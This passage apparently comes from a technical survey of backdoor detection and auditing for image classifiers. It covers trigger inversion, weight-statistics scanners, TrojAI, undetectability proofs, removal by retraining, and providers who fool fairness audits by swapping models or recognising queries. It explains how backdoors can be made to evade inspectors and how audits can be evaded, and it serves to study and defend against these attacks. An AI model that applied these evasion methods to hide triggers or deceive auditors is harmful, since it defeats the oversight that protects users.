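The mask has a value for every pixel, from 0 (the picture shows through) to 1 (the pattern replaces it), and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term is low when the pattern makes the model output label t. The second is the area the pattern covers, weighted by λ. This is the same kind of gradient search that produces an adversarial patch, with a penalty on size.

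The method then compares the mask areas. Suppose nine labels of a ten-label network need masks of 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 90 and 97 pixels, while "dog" needs only 12. The median is 79, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826 to estimate a standard deviation, which gives 11.1. The dog mask is 67 pixels below the median, or 6.0 estimated standard deviations. The usual cut-off is 2, so the method flags "dog". It doesn't flag the label with the 62-pixel mask, which is only 1.5 estimated standard deviations below the median.

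A recovered pattern is useful evidence because the auditor can paste it onto new pictures and see whether it changes how the network classifies them. It doesn't prove that anyone planted the pattern, since networks can also learn exploitable shortcuts from ordinary data.

The search can fail if the trigger isn't small. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, note that Neural Cleanse works well on patches but can miss triggers spread over the whole picture, such as faint overlays and warps. Two later methods try to fix this. FeatureRE searches for the trigger's effect on the network's internal features, and UNICORN searches both pixels and features.

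The search also assumes a single target label. In one version of BadNets, each marked digit got the label of the next digit up, so the marked images did not all get the same label. An auditor could search separately for each pair of original and target labels, but trigger inversion is already slow. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Neural Cleanse takes over eight days on a model with 250 labels, or about 46 minutes per label. At that rate, checking all 62,250 pairs would take more than five years.

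### Reading the weights

Weight analysis can be much faster. Yu and colleagues built a detector called DFBScanner that looks only at a network's last layer, which turns a list of features h into logits. When training shows the network a picture with label t, gradient descent changes that label's weights by

$$\Delta w_t=\eta\,(1-p_t)\,h$$

where p is the probability the network currently gives the label and η is the learning rate. A cat relabelled "dog" therefore changes the weights much more than a real dog that the network already recognises. All the poisoned pictures contain the trigger, so their pushes along the trigger's features add up. The target label's weights can end up visibly larger than the others.

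The trace doesn't always appear in the same place. In some of the networks that Yu and colleagues examined, the target label had the highest average weight. In a ResNet-18 with a faint overlay as its trigger, the constant added to the logit rose. In others, only the upper or lower end of the weights shifted. DFBScanner therefore combines several measures and compares them with typical scores for clean models. In tests with more than 5,000 backdoored models, covering 12 architectures and 20 kinds of trigger, it detected 97.17 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.95 per cent of clean models, taking about a millisecond per model.

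Even this low false-alarm rate could be a problem on a large public repository. Suppose it holds a million models and one in a thousand has a backdoor. DFBScanner would catch about 970 of the 1,000 backdoored models, but it would also flag about 9,500 clean ones, so roughly nine in ten alarms would be false. The scanner would still be a useful first filter, because a slower method could check about 10,500 models instead of a million.

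Some attacks may also leave the last layer looking normal. Reese and colleagues describe one called BadEncoder, which plants the backdoor in an image encoder that other people build on. If a user trains a new last layer on clean pictures, the training never adjusts that layer's weights to fit a poisoned picture.

### TrojAI's hidden test models

People who test a detector only on their own models can easily end up with one that recognises their habits in building models. The TrojAI programme tried to prevent this. Research teams packaged each detector as a self-contained program and sent it to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen, on machines cut off from the internet. NIST published the scores on a leaderboard also open to outside teams. It did not send out the test models, because people could then have solved the cases by hand, and the programme was meant to produce automatic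 tools.

The programme generated 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. Its image-classification rounds used 6,790:

| Round | Public models | Hidden test models | Further holdout models |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| August 2020 | 1,104 | 144 | 144 |
| December 2020 | 1,008 | 288 | 288 |
| February 2021 | 1,007 | 288 | 288 |
| September 2022 | 288 | 216 | 216 |
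| June 2024 (removal) | 287 | 24 | none |

The number of models limits how finely the leaderboard can rank detectors. If a detector classifies 90 per cent of 144 models correctly, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way. With 288 models, it is about three and a half.

NIST also ran official submissions on the public models, to see how much better they did there than on the hidden ones. A large gap means that the detector has overfitted, so it relies on peculiarities of the public models that have nothing to do with backdoors. Overfitting is easiest when there are few models to learn from. An April 2024 round on language models had only 12 public models. A meaningless yes-or-no statistic has about a 1 in 4,096 chance of sorting all 12 correctly, so a team that tried 10,000 such statistics should expect two or three to look perfect.

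Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis works best on small models, when the inspector has a set of comparable models for reference. On large, complex models it gets much worse because the traces of a backdoor become statistically insignificant. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a backdoor raises k of a network's N weights by an amount Δ, and a detector looks at the average weight. If the weights otherwise vary independently with standard deviation σ, the backdoor shifts the average by this many standard errors:

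$$z=\frac{k\Delta/N}{\sigma/\sqrt N}=\frac{k\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt N}$$

Going from 10 million weights to 9 billion, the size of the largest TrojAI models, divides z by 30 if k and Δ stay the same. An obvious score of 10 becomes 0.33. DFBScanner partly avoids this by checking one small layer, where N is much lower.

Trigger inversion remained more effective as models grew. Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competitive rounds, although it needs far more computation. Detectors also didn't transfer easily between fields. A technique that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took the teams a lot of work.

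### How researchers test detectors

Few detectors outside TrojAI have faced such a careful test. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025. Researchers had tested more than 73 per cent of the defences on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10, and only about 20 per cent of the papers used the full 1,000-label ImageNet task. Most tests used simple visible patches and wrongly labelled pictures. Hardly any included an attacker who knew about the defence and tried to get round it, though tests of that kind broke many defences against adversarial examples.

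Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own on a representative set of defences. Several that did well on easy data did substantially worse on harder data and against subtler attacks. Published detection rates therefore probably overstate how well these defences would work on a large modern network, and they are even less reliable for predicting performance against a determined attacker.

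Auditors might hope that every backdoor leaves a clear trace somewhere. Tajalli and colleagues looked for traces of ten attacks in three places: the picture, the network's internal features and its parameters. Their summary by type of attack is roughly this:

| Type of attack | Trace in the picture | Trace in the features | Trace in the parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch or overlay | low to mixed | high | high |
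| Barely visible trigger | low | mixed | mixed to high |
| Designed to blend in with clean features | mixed | low | mixed |
| Correct labels | high | low to mixed | low |
| Attacker controls training or weights | mixed | high | mixed to high |

Every type of backdoor left a noticeable trace in at least one of three places (the images, the features or the parameters), which is a good reason to combine methods. However, the image and feature measurements, and some of the parameter measurements, compare clean images with images that contain the trigger. An auditor doesn't have the trigger, so even a large trace in these measurements may be hard to find.

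Detection also depends on how a measure combines the channels. DFBA, the attack that edits one channel in each layer, stands out under measures that report the most unusual channel, but much less under another way of combining them. Some attacks that did not stand out had failed to plant a working backdoor. One of those designed to blend in worked only 0.26 per cent of the time on Tiny ImageNet with 0.3 per cent of the data poisoned.

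### What "undetectable" means

An attack that evades today's detectors may fail against next year's. To claim more than that, theorists define undetectability with a game. A referee secretly tosses a coin and gives an inspector either a clean model or a backdoored one, and the inspector decides whether to flag it. The inspector's advantage is

$$\text{Adv}=\big|\,P(\text{flag}\mid\text{backdoored})-P(\text{flag}\mid\text{clean})\,\big|$$

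which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for a guess. A backdoor is undetectable if the advantage of every efficient inspector shrinks towards zero as the models get larger. Efficient means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size, which rules out trying every possible trigger.

A planted pattern is black-box undetectable if inspectors who can only submit inputs and see outputs cannot detect it. It is white-box undetectable if even inspectors who have every weight cannot detect it, which is much harder to achieve.

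*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) defines black-box and white-box undetectability and proves a result about each. The black-box result shows that a malicious trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that nobody without a secret key can efficiently find even one input on which the altered and original models differ. The proof assumes only that one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, exist, an assumption most modern cryptography already depends on.

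An inspector with access to the weights can find signs of this backdoor that no realistic number of queries would reveal. Even with full access, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is infeasible, but Goldwasser and colleagues make no effort to hide the added machinery. Someone who examines the network's structure might therefore notice a part with no obvious purpose.

The white-box result is more alarming but much narrower. It covers two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, whose first set of weights is random and never trained. The malicious trainer uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers. Checking the data and the code would not reveal this, so a client would also have to verify where the random numbers came from.

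These networks are very different from a modern convolutional classifier, which learns its filters over many layers. In one of the two cases, the secret key may not even be useful. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that an attacker without the key can efficiently produce stronger adversarial examples than the key provides.

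### How a detector would solve a hard puzzle

The white-box proofs rule out detectors that nobody has invented yet. They do this by reduction, which means showing that a good detector would also solve a problem that theorists believe is intractable.

In Choudhary and colleagues' proof, from May 2026, the puzzle is sparse PCA detection. A solver receives a list of vectors of random numbers. Either they are pure noise, or they vary slightly more along one hidden direction that involves only a few of the coordinates. The solver has to say which. If the extra variation is weak enough, theorists believe that no efficient method does much better than guessing. The argument then goes like this:

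1. Suppose an efficient detector could tell backdoored models from clean ones.
2. Take any instance of the puzzle and convert it into a network by a quick, fixed procedure. Pure noise produces a network with exactly the same statistics as a clean model, and a hidden direction produces one with exactly the same statistics as a backdoored model.
3. Run the detector on that network. Its verdict solves the puzzle.
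4. If no efficient method can solve the puzzle, no such detector exists.

It makes no difference whether the detector's designer knows how the attack works, as long as the attacker's random choices stay secret.

The proof that exact verification is NP-hard also turned a puzzle into a network, but it showed only that some networks are hard to check. An attacker needs the backdoored network to be hard to check nearly every time, so the backdoor proofs need puzzles whose typical random instances are hard. For sparse PCA, the belief that typical instances are hard rests on the planted clique conjecture, which is unproved. According to the conjecture, if someone hides a group of people who all know one another in a large random social network, no efficient method can detect the group when it is much smaller than the square root of the total number of people.

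### Compared with which clean model?

The May theorem covers convolutional networks and vision transformers that end in one or more fully connected layers, as most image classifiers do, which is a large advance on the single-layer networks of 2022. But it shows only that no efficient inspector can tell the backdoored model from a noisy copy of a trained network, which serves as the clean model in the game. Choudhary and colleagues made this copy by adding random noise to some of the network's weights, because nobody can write down the statistics of normally trained weights. They kept the noise weak enough that the copy gave the same answer as the original on at least 97 per cent of images in every test.

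The argument is that a sound detector must pass the noisy copy, which behaves like the original and has no backdoor, and so must also pass the backdoored model, because it can't distinguish the two. This is true of a detector that has to be right about every possible model. An auditor has an easier task, because developers don't normally add random noise to a finished classifier before publishing it. A check for such noise would flag both models and so have no advantage in the distinguishing game, but in practice it might catch the attack with few false alarms. The theorem leaves open whether anyone could spot the noise among ordinary trained weights.

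The experiments also show a large difference in accuracy, which an inspector can measure without a sophisticated detector. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, ResNet-18 and its noisy copy both scored 94.3 per cent, while the backdoored version averaged 85.2 per cent. Across three data sets, the backdoored convolutional networks lost between 5.9 and 9.1 percentage points, and the noisy copies lost at most 0.2. An inspector with a thousand labelled pictures and a good idea of what the model should score would notice most of these losses. Backdoored transformers lost only 0.2 to 1.4 points, so this check would often miss them.

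This means that the convolutional networks in the experiments were detectable. It doesn't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become ever wider and gives no figure for a network of any particular size. Further training can restore most of the accuracy, but it would also change the weights, so the proof wouldn't necessarily cover the retrained network.

Choudhary and colleagues tried three existing detectors on ten backdoored models and ten noisy copies for each of nine combinations of network and data set. Added up, their results are:

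| Detector | Backdoored models flagged | Noisy copies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 30 of 90 | 31 of 90 |
| FeatureRE | 29 of 90 | 28 of 90 |
| UNICORN | 28 of 90 | 15 of 90 |

Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE were useless in the experiment. UNICORN did somewhat better than chance, but it missed more than two thirds of the backdoors. All three work by trigger inversion, so the experiment provides no evidence about detectors that analyse weight statistics, such as DFBScanner. Only the theorem covers those detectors, and it uses an unusual clean model.

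### A backdoor that unlimited computing can't find

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues proved that their backdoor is statistically undetectable, meaning that the honest and backdoored models have almost the same probability distribution. Even an inspector with unlimited computing power could tell them apart at most slightly better than by guessing. This part of the proof needs no unproved assumption.

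The network has to meet three conditions. Its first layer must be a random matrix that shrinks the input and stays frozen during training. The later layers must roughly preserve distances, so that different inputs to them always produce clearly different outputs. And the network's inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range, as pixel values are. Ordinary convolutional networks fail the first condition because they learn their first-layer filters. Ordinary classifiers also tend to fail the second because they squeeze many features into a few logits, so Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the backdoor on a network that outputs a list of numbers describing each picture, much as a face-recognition network does.

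Unlike the others, this backdoor lets someone with the key change any input by a large distance while leaving the output nearly the same. In the demonstration, a picture of an ankle boot with a strong pattern added got almost the same output as the original. Without the key, finding any such pair of inputs is infeasible if certain lattice problems are hard. Much of post-quantum cryptography relies on the same family of problems. The backdoor could let a heavily altered picture still count as a match, but the theorem gives no way to make the model classify a stop sign as a speed-limit sign or match one person's face to another's.

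The guarantee is also weak at realistic sizes. If the first layer turns n input numbers into m outputs, the best possible inspector's advantage is at most of order

$$\sqrt{m/n}$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The demonstration network had 784 inputs and 256 outputs in its first layer, which gives 0.57, so the theorem hardly limits an inspector at all. To bring the figure down to 0.01, a first layer that takes in the 150,528 numbers of a 224-by-224 colour picture could have only about 15 outputs. That would discard most of the information in the picture.

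Bogdanov and colleagues also planted much stronger backdoors in single random layers. Four standard algorithms failed to find anything comparable in the settings tested, and a common statistical test detected nothing unusual in the weights. The researchers acknowledge that the statistical guarantee does not cover backdoors this strong, although such backdoors may still be undetectable in practice.

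Proofs for some kinds of network show that a scan that finds nothing can't, in general, rule out a backdoor. No theorem yet shows that an inspector can't tell a backdoored convolutional network from a normally trained one, but there is no reason to think the problem is limited to the networks the proofs cover.

### Disabling a backdoor nobody has found

If a search can't establish whether a model has a backdoor, an operator can still try to make any backdoor harmless without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers, much like the randomized smoothing that produces certificates. This works even if a malicious trainer designed every weight, provided the trigger changes a picture much less than the noise does.

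Adding noise can neutralise a trigger, but the operator has to know roughly how large the trigger is. An attacker who knows the noise level can choose a trigger that exceeds it. The method works best against small changes to a file, and it doesn't work against a sticker in front of a camera because the sticker changes the picture too much.

The masking defences against adversarial patches should also help against stickers used as triggers. Their guarantee depends only on the labels the model gives to masked pictures, so it holds for a planted trigger as well as for a patch optimised later. The limits on size and accuracy still apply. A 32-pixel patch covers about 2 per cent of a picture, while a pair of sunglasses covers much more of a cropped face.

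Other methods change the model to remove the backdoor. Fine-Pruning, from 2018, removes units that seem to serve only the backdoor, and some newer methods train a new network to imitate the suspect model's useful behaviour. TrojAI turned to removal in its later years because discarding an expensive model is often impractical. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved scientific problem. The methods they tried reduced the threat, but nobody could be sure that a treated model was clean.

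The simplest treatment for a backdoor is to train the model a little more on clean pictures. Choudhary and colleagues did this with networks they had backdoored themselves, retraining only the fully connected layers on about 390 to 730 pictures. The table shows how often the trigger worked before and after 20 passes through those pictures. ConvNet is a small convolutional network, and GTSRB is a set of pictures of German traffic signs.

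| Data set | ConvNet | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.5% → over 99% | 93.5% → 40.3% | 99.6% → over 99% |
| SVHN | 75.5% → 71.1% | 80.4% → 3.1% | 95.5% → 63.6% |
| GTSRB | 75.0% → 4.9% | 60.8% → 21.9% | 70.8% → 56.2% |

The treatment nearly eliminated the backdoor in two cases and had almost no effect in three. Clean accuracy often recovered after a single pass, even where the trigger still worked almost every time. An operator who watched only accuracy would therefore wrongly conclude that the model was repaired. Using more pictures or retraining every layer might have worked better.

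In theory, an attacker can make a backdoor fully resistant to retraining. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a network into one of similar size that gives the same answers but doesn't change under gradient descent, whatever the training data. Retraining would leave the backdoor in place, but a user who compared the weights before and after would see that none had changed, which almost never happens in a network that hasn't been tampered with.

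## What an auditor can learn from queries alone

Most methods of finding a backdoor need the model's weights, which outside auditors often can't get. If the provider is honest, an auditor can use queries alone to measure how often a vision system fails on ordinary pictures. Queries can also expose many weaknesses, but they can't show that a system has none. A provider who cheats can distort even the measured failure rate on ordinary pictures.

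### What a clean test record proves

Suppose an auditor picks n pictures at random from the kind the system will meet in use, and the system gets every one right. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is

$$(1-p)^n\approx e^{-pn}$$

If a model's failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent random tests without a failure drops to 5 per cent when pn is about 3. After n clean tests, the auditor can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Three hundred clean tests give a bound of 1 per cent, and three million give a bound of one in a million. A single failure among those three million would raise the bound to about 1.6 in a million.

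A camera network that processes ten million images a day could meet the one-in-a-million bound and still fail ten times a day. Tightening the bound to one failure a day would take thirty million tests without a failure. Someone also has to label every test image correctly. At five seconds each, labeling three million images takes more than 4,000 hours, or about two years of full-time work.

The bound covers only pictures like the ones tested. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, gives the example of a self-driving car that is tested on data with very little snow but driven only in a snowy region. If one test picture in 10,000 shows snow, the auditor needs about 30,000 pictures for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. A thousand test pictures would probably include none, so a perfect score on them would be no evidence of how the car performs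 in snow.

An auditor who thinks of snow can test it separately, but conditions that nobody has thought of are harder to test for. Srivastava considers failures scattered at random over a share ε of all possible inputs, and shows that m queries have at most an mε chance of hitting one, even if the auditor uses earlier answers to choose each new query. Real networks usually have weaknesses that are easier to find than these scattered failures, as Square Attack's low query counts showed. Auditors can use the same query attacks, and a successful attack proves that a weakness exists.

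### One pattern against all of them

If the attack fails, the auditor has learned much less. Consider a square of 4 by 4 pixels in a colour picture. It holds 48 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible patterns is

$$256^{48}\approx 4\times10^{115}$$

If an auditor tries three million of these patterns at random on one picture and none causes an error, the auditor can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in a million of all the patterns would. But one in a million of 4 × 10¹¹⁵ is still 4 × 10¹⁰⁹ patterns, and the auditor has to rule out all of them because an attacker needs only one.

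An auditor couldn't feasibly test every pattern even if each of the 48 numbers could only be 0 or 255. There would be about 281 trillion patterns for one position in one picture, and testing them all at ten million a day would take 77,000 years.

Someone who planted a backdoor already knows the trigger, but an auditor has to search for it. If the network responds only to the complete pattern, the scores don't change as a guess gets closer, and the search is no better than random. An auditor can compute a smoothing certificate from labels alone, but it covers only small changes to the input, and only for the smoothed version of the model.

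### When the provider can swap the model

All of this assumes that the auditor tests the same model that the public will meet. An audit may decide whether a company can sell its system, which gives the company a reason to cheat. Most research on cheating concerns fairness, and in particular demographic parity, which compares how often a model gives a positive answer to two groups of people:

$$\mu=P(\text{positive}\mid\text{group 1})-P(\text{positive}\mid\text{group 0})$$

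Suppose a camera at a gate either lets people through or sends them to a guard. If it lets through 90 per cent of one group and 88 per cent of another, the gap between the two rates is 0.02. This gap doesn't measure whether the camera's decisions are right.

*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) describes the audit as a game. The provider presents a model, and the auditor queries it, choosing each query based on earlier answers. Afterwards the provider may switch to any other model of the same declared type, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the audited queries. Otherwise the auditor could expose the switch by repeating a query.

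They then worked out how far the gap could move. If the model type can fit any set of answers, the gaps that remain possible span a range of

$$2-(s_1+s_0)$$

where s₁ and s₀ are the shares of the two groups that the auditor checked. At one extreme, the new model lets through every unchecked person in group 1 and nobody unchecked in group 0. At the other, it does the reverse. With 10,000 people in each group and 1,000 checked in each, the range is 1.8, out of a possible 2. To narrow it to 0.1, the auditor would have to check 95 per cent of everyone.

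The formula depends on how many people the auditor checks in each group but not on which ones. Choosing queries cleverly is therefore no better than randomly sampling the same number of people from each group. This is because, when the model could be any function, its output for one person gives the auditor no information about its output for anyone else.

Real models can't represent every possible function. In Godinot and colleagues' experiments on tables of student, court and census records, simple linear models left a dishonest provider little room to mislead an auditor on the two larger data sets. Flexible models based on decision trees left almost the whole range open on the student and census data. The experiments didn't include image models, but convolutional networks can also be very flexible. Nakkiran's ResNet-18, for instance, learned even deliberately wrong labels.

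*Audit Me If You Can* (2026) reports that well-chosen queries cut the cost of fairness audits of language models by a factor of ten. This need not contradict the theorem, because the method assumes an honest provider and works best when the auditor has a substitute model that resembles the target. The theorem covers auditors who have neither advantage. Even with an honest provider, the method's bound holds only for one measure, one population and one moment.

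In August 2026, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculated how much unfairness a company can add after an audit. Let N be the number of people whose answers the company would change to make the gap as wide as possible, B the number the auditor can check, and s the size of the larger group. The company can always widen the gap by at least

$$\frac{N-B}{s}$$

if B is smaller than N. In the gate example, the company would admit the 1,000 people it now stops in the favoured group and stop the 8,800 it now admits in the other, so N is 9,800. With 1,000 checks, the gap can grow by 0.88, from 0.02 to 0.90, even if the auditor spends every check on someone the company would like to change. When the groups are equal in size, as here, the bound is exact.

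No company could do this unnoticed, because nearly everyone in one group would end up with the guard. The calculation assumes the company can choose any model. When Verma and colleagues restricted it to logistic regression or a neural network, it could add less unfairness than the formula allows. The formula therefore shows only what an auditor can rule out from the audit answers. Complaints from users or a second audit could rule out much more.

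### Hiding which answers count

A provider that recognises the auditor's queries can change some of the answers without needing a second model. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, describe a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were searching Meta's public advertisement library for scams. Meta tracked the keywords they used, ran the same searches and deleted the advertisements it found. The library then looked cleaner to the regulators, although Meta had not introduced systematic checks on advertisers.

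The provider may need to alter very few answers to hide a gap that exceeds the legal tolerance. Each altered answer moves the measured gap by at most one divided by the size of the smaller group in the audit. With 400 queries split evenly between two groups, two altered answers can hide an excess of 0.01, while hiding an excess of 0.10 would take 20. Even if no answers are altered, an audit of this size can't reliably detect an excess of 0.01, because chance alone typically moves its result by up to 0.05.

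An auditor can set traps by including some queries whose honest answers are already known, perhaps from using the service as an ordinary customer. These are called canaries. If the provider alters m of n answers and the auditor has k canaries, each of which the provider fails to recognise with probability q, the chance of catching the provider is

$$1-\Big(1-q\,\frac mn\Big)^k$$

With five canaries and q = 0.8, two altered answers in 400 give the auditor only a 2 per cent chance.

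An August 2026 protocol by Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues forces the provider to alter more answers. The auditor and provider agree on a large set of candidate inputs, and the provider answers them all and commits to the answers. The auditor then collects a random subset of the answers through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method for reading a database entry without revealing which one. To retrieve an answer, the auditor encrypts a list with a 1 at that answer's position and 0 everywhere else. The provider combines the encrypted list with its stored answers, and only the auditor can decrypt the result. Even with a gigabyte of stored answers, one retrieval takes about an eighth of a second.

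The provider no longer knows which 400 answers matter. To be safe, it has to make the whole candidate set look fair, with a margin in case the random sample is unfavourable. For 2,000 candidates and the same excess of 0.01, the paper's formula implies that the provider must alter about 220 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of passing. Five canaries would then catch it 37 per cent of the time.

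That figure is probably too optimistic. The formula gives a number of changes that is enough for the provider, but fewer would do. If both groups get positive answers about half the time, a standard normal approximation puts the number nearer 84 and the chance of detection at about 16 per cent. The paper's tests on credit, court and hate-speech data use the same formula, so they may also overstate the protocol's benefit in finding that it often doubles the chance of detection. When one group made up only 8 per cent of the candidates, detection remained unlikely even with 50 canaries.

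Several auditors could also pool their private queries, which would be harder for a provider to recognise, but the auditors would have to trust one another. In *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) simulated 20 honest auditors and two who secretly worked for the provider. Those two made an unfair model pass the audit by reporting invented counts.

### From fairness to robustness

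*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) suggests treating robustness, such as whether a model still recognizes a stop sign with a sticker on it, as a comparison between two groups, the original pictures and altered copies of them. This works well for alterations that happen by chance, like rain, blur or sensor noise. The auditor samples them, measures how much accuracy falls, and calculates a margin of error as in a fairness audit.

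An attacker's alterations are different because the attacker chooses the worst one. Let c(x + δ) be 1 if the model labels picture x correctly after alteration δ, and 0 if it doesn't. Random testing estimates the left-hand quantity, and robust accuracy is the right-hand one:

$$\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[c(x+\delta)\big]\qquad\qquad \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\min_\delta\,c(x+\delta)\Big]$$

If one alteration in a million fools the model on every picture, the first is 99.9999 per cent and the second is zero.

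Providers can cheat in the same ways here. A provider can show the auditor a defended network and deploy a more accurate, undefended one. It can also recognise a query attack by its long run of similar pictures and return the original label every time. An auditor who sees the attack fail would credit the model with robustness it doesn't have.

However, hiding unfairness takes much more cheating than hiding a backdoor. To hide unfairness, a provider has to give false answers about many people, which is why canaries and hidden query sets can help. A provider hiding a backdoor can answer every query honestly, because the model behaves well until the trigger appears, so there are no false answers to catch. In Verma and colleagues' formula, a larger audit gradually reduces the scope for cheating, but this doesn't hold for backdoors, because a single untested pattern is enough to serve as the trigger.

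An auditor of robustness can use a single example, such as an altered stop sign that the model misses every time, to show that someone could exploit the model, whereas an auditor of fairness needs more than the model's answer for one person to show that it treats a group unfairly.

### Is black-box access enough?

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need more than queries. They want auditors to have the model's weights and "outside-the-box" information, which includes training data, code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results. Companies have an interest in giving less. Google, lobbying on the EU's draft AI Act in 2021, claimed that there would always be better ways to check a system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues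 call this unsubstantiated.

The argument for giving auditors a network's weights is very convincing for attacks on vision systems. Many black-box attacks are slow substitutes for white-box ones. One backward pass through a network gives the gradient for a 224-by-224 colour picture, while estimating it by finite differences takes 301,056 queries, two for each colour value. An auditor with the weights can therefore test far more pictures, and can also attack the network's internal features directly. Black-box attacks are still worth running, because they sometimes succeed where a defence has made the gradient useless.

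Development records can show where the training pictures came from and whether anyone checked them for tampering. They can also show which tests the developer skipped, so the auditor can concentrate on those. For face recognition, they can include the match threshold.

Cathy O'Neil, who audits algorithms for companies and regulators, defended black-box auditing in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a post on the blog mathbabe. Casper and colleagues had objected that black-box auditors must guess which inputs to try. O'Neil replied that her audits use all the historical data she can get, so they show how the system treated actual people. Casper and colleagues had also objected that queries don't reveal which component failed or how to repair it. O'Neil thinks an auditor's job is to decide whether something is going wrong, not to diagnose or repair it, and that an auditor who is also paid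 for repairs has a conflict of interest. She doesn't mind if a model reasons badly, as long as it consistently passes discrimination tests.

O'Neil is largely right when the question is how a system has treated people. If a camera stopped one group far more often than another, an auditor can prove it from the records without the model's weights. Using real records also avoids a mistake that auditors can easily make with invented queries. *P2NIA* (Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues, 2025) took an income-prediction model trained on Californians and audited it with data on people from other US states. The model's true gap between men and women was 0.01, but the estimates were wrong by 0.13 on average, even though the answers were the model's true outputs.

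But historical data go beyond query access, because the company has to hand them over. Casper and colleagues would count at least part of them as outside-the-box information. The data can also omit failures that an auditor needs to see. When a detector misses a person altogether, the log may contain no entry to examine.

A study of medical models further supports O'Neil's side. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies. GPT-6 Astra, a language model, could only query the copies for predictions, yet it found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written for the purpose found all 24 flaws. For two networks without planted flaws, access to the weights hardly improved GPT-6 Astra's description of what the networks computed.

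These were favourable conditions for an auditor. The models had 25 inputs, compared with 150,528 for a small photograph, and the instructions named the three kinds of problem to look for. The flaws were also large, with some affecting groups that made up 6 to 13 per cent of patients. A random sample of 50 patients has about a 95 per cent chance of including someone from a 6 per cent group. The language model also raised many doubtful alarms, as 60 per cent of its 1,089 checkable reports failed the check that Liu and Yang had fixed in advance. The result is good evidence that queries can find broad errors, but little evidence about whether they can find a trigger that never appears by chance.

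Casper and colleagues have the better argument about deliberate attacks. History contains only the attacks that people have already tried. A network with a backdoor would pass O'Neil's tests as consistently as a clean one until someone used the trigger. Access to the weights makes backdoors easier to find, although some could still escape detection.

O'Neil disagrees with Casper and colleagues about explanations partly because they have different purposes in mind. O'Neil considers explanations of algorithms almost always nonsense, and an audit of outcomes can do without them. But some laws entitle a person harmed by an automated decision to an explanation, and a regulator may need to know whether a developer was careless. Queries are a weak basis for explaining a decision or judging a developer's care. Casper and colleagues put more hope in understanding a network's internal mechanisms, though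 they acknowledge that no one yet knows how to do this thoroughly for large models.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) sensibly treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because queries provide direct evidence about the system, and leaves open which cases call for more. An audit of a camera system that someone might want to fool needs more than black-box access.

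### What each remedy would reveal

Companies object to deeper audits mainly because they might leak trade secrets, and leaked weights would also help attackers. The available remedies differ in how much they disclose:

| Remedy | What the provider discloses | What the auditor gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights under confidentiality | The whole model, to the auditor only | Much stronger attacks and a search for backdoors | A well-hidden backdoor, or a later swap |
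| The auditor's own private test data | Answers to queries | A check for false answers | Cheating small enough to look like ordinary error |
| Hidden query set | Answers to the audited queries | Cheating takes more false answers | A later swap, or a backdoor |
| Proof that the audited model is in use | A sealed record of the model, and often its design | Protection against a swap | Any fault in the audited model itself |

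A company can give an auditor access to the weights without sending a copy. Casper and colleagues suggest an interface through which auditors can run any analysis on the model while the weights stay on the company's servers. Auditors could also work at the company's offices, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors visit nuclear plants. Financial auditors already handle secrets under contracts and laws that punish leaks. Of the four remedies, access to the weights discloses the most, but it is the only one that lets the auditor compute gradients.

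In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) studied an auditor who has correctly labelled examples and accuses the provider of cheating if too many of the provider's answers disagree with the labels. Private test data like these contain no new information about the model, but they must stay secret because a provider that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

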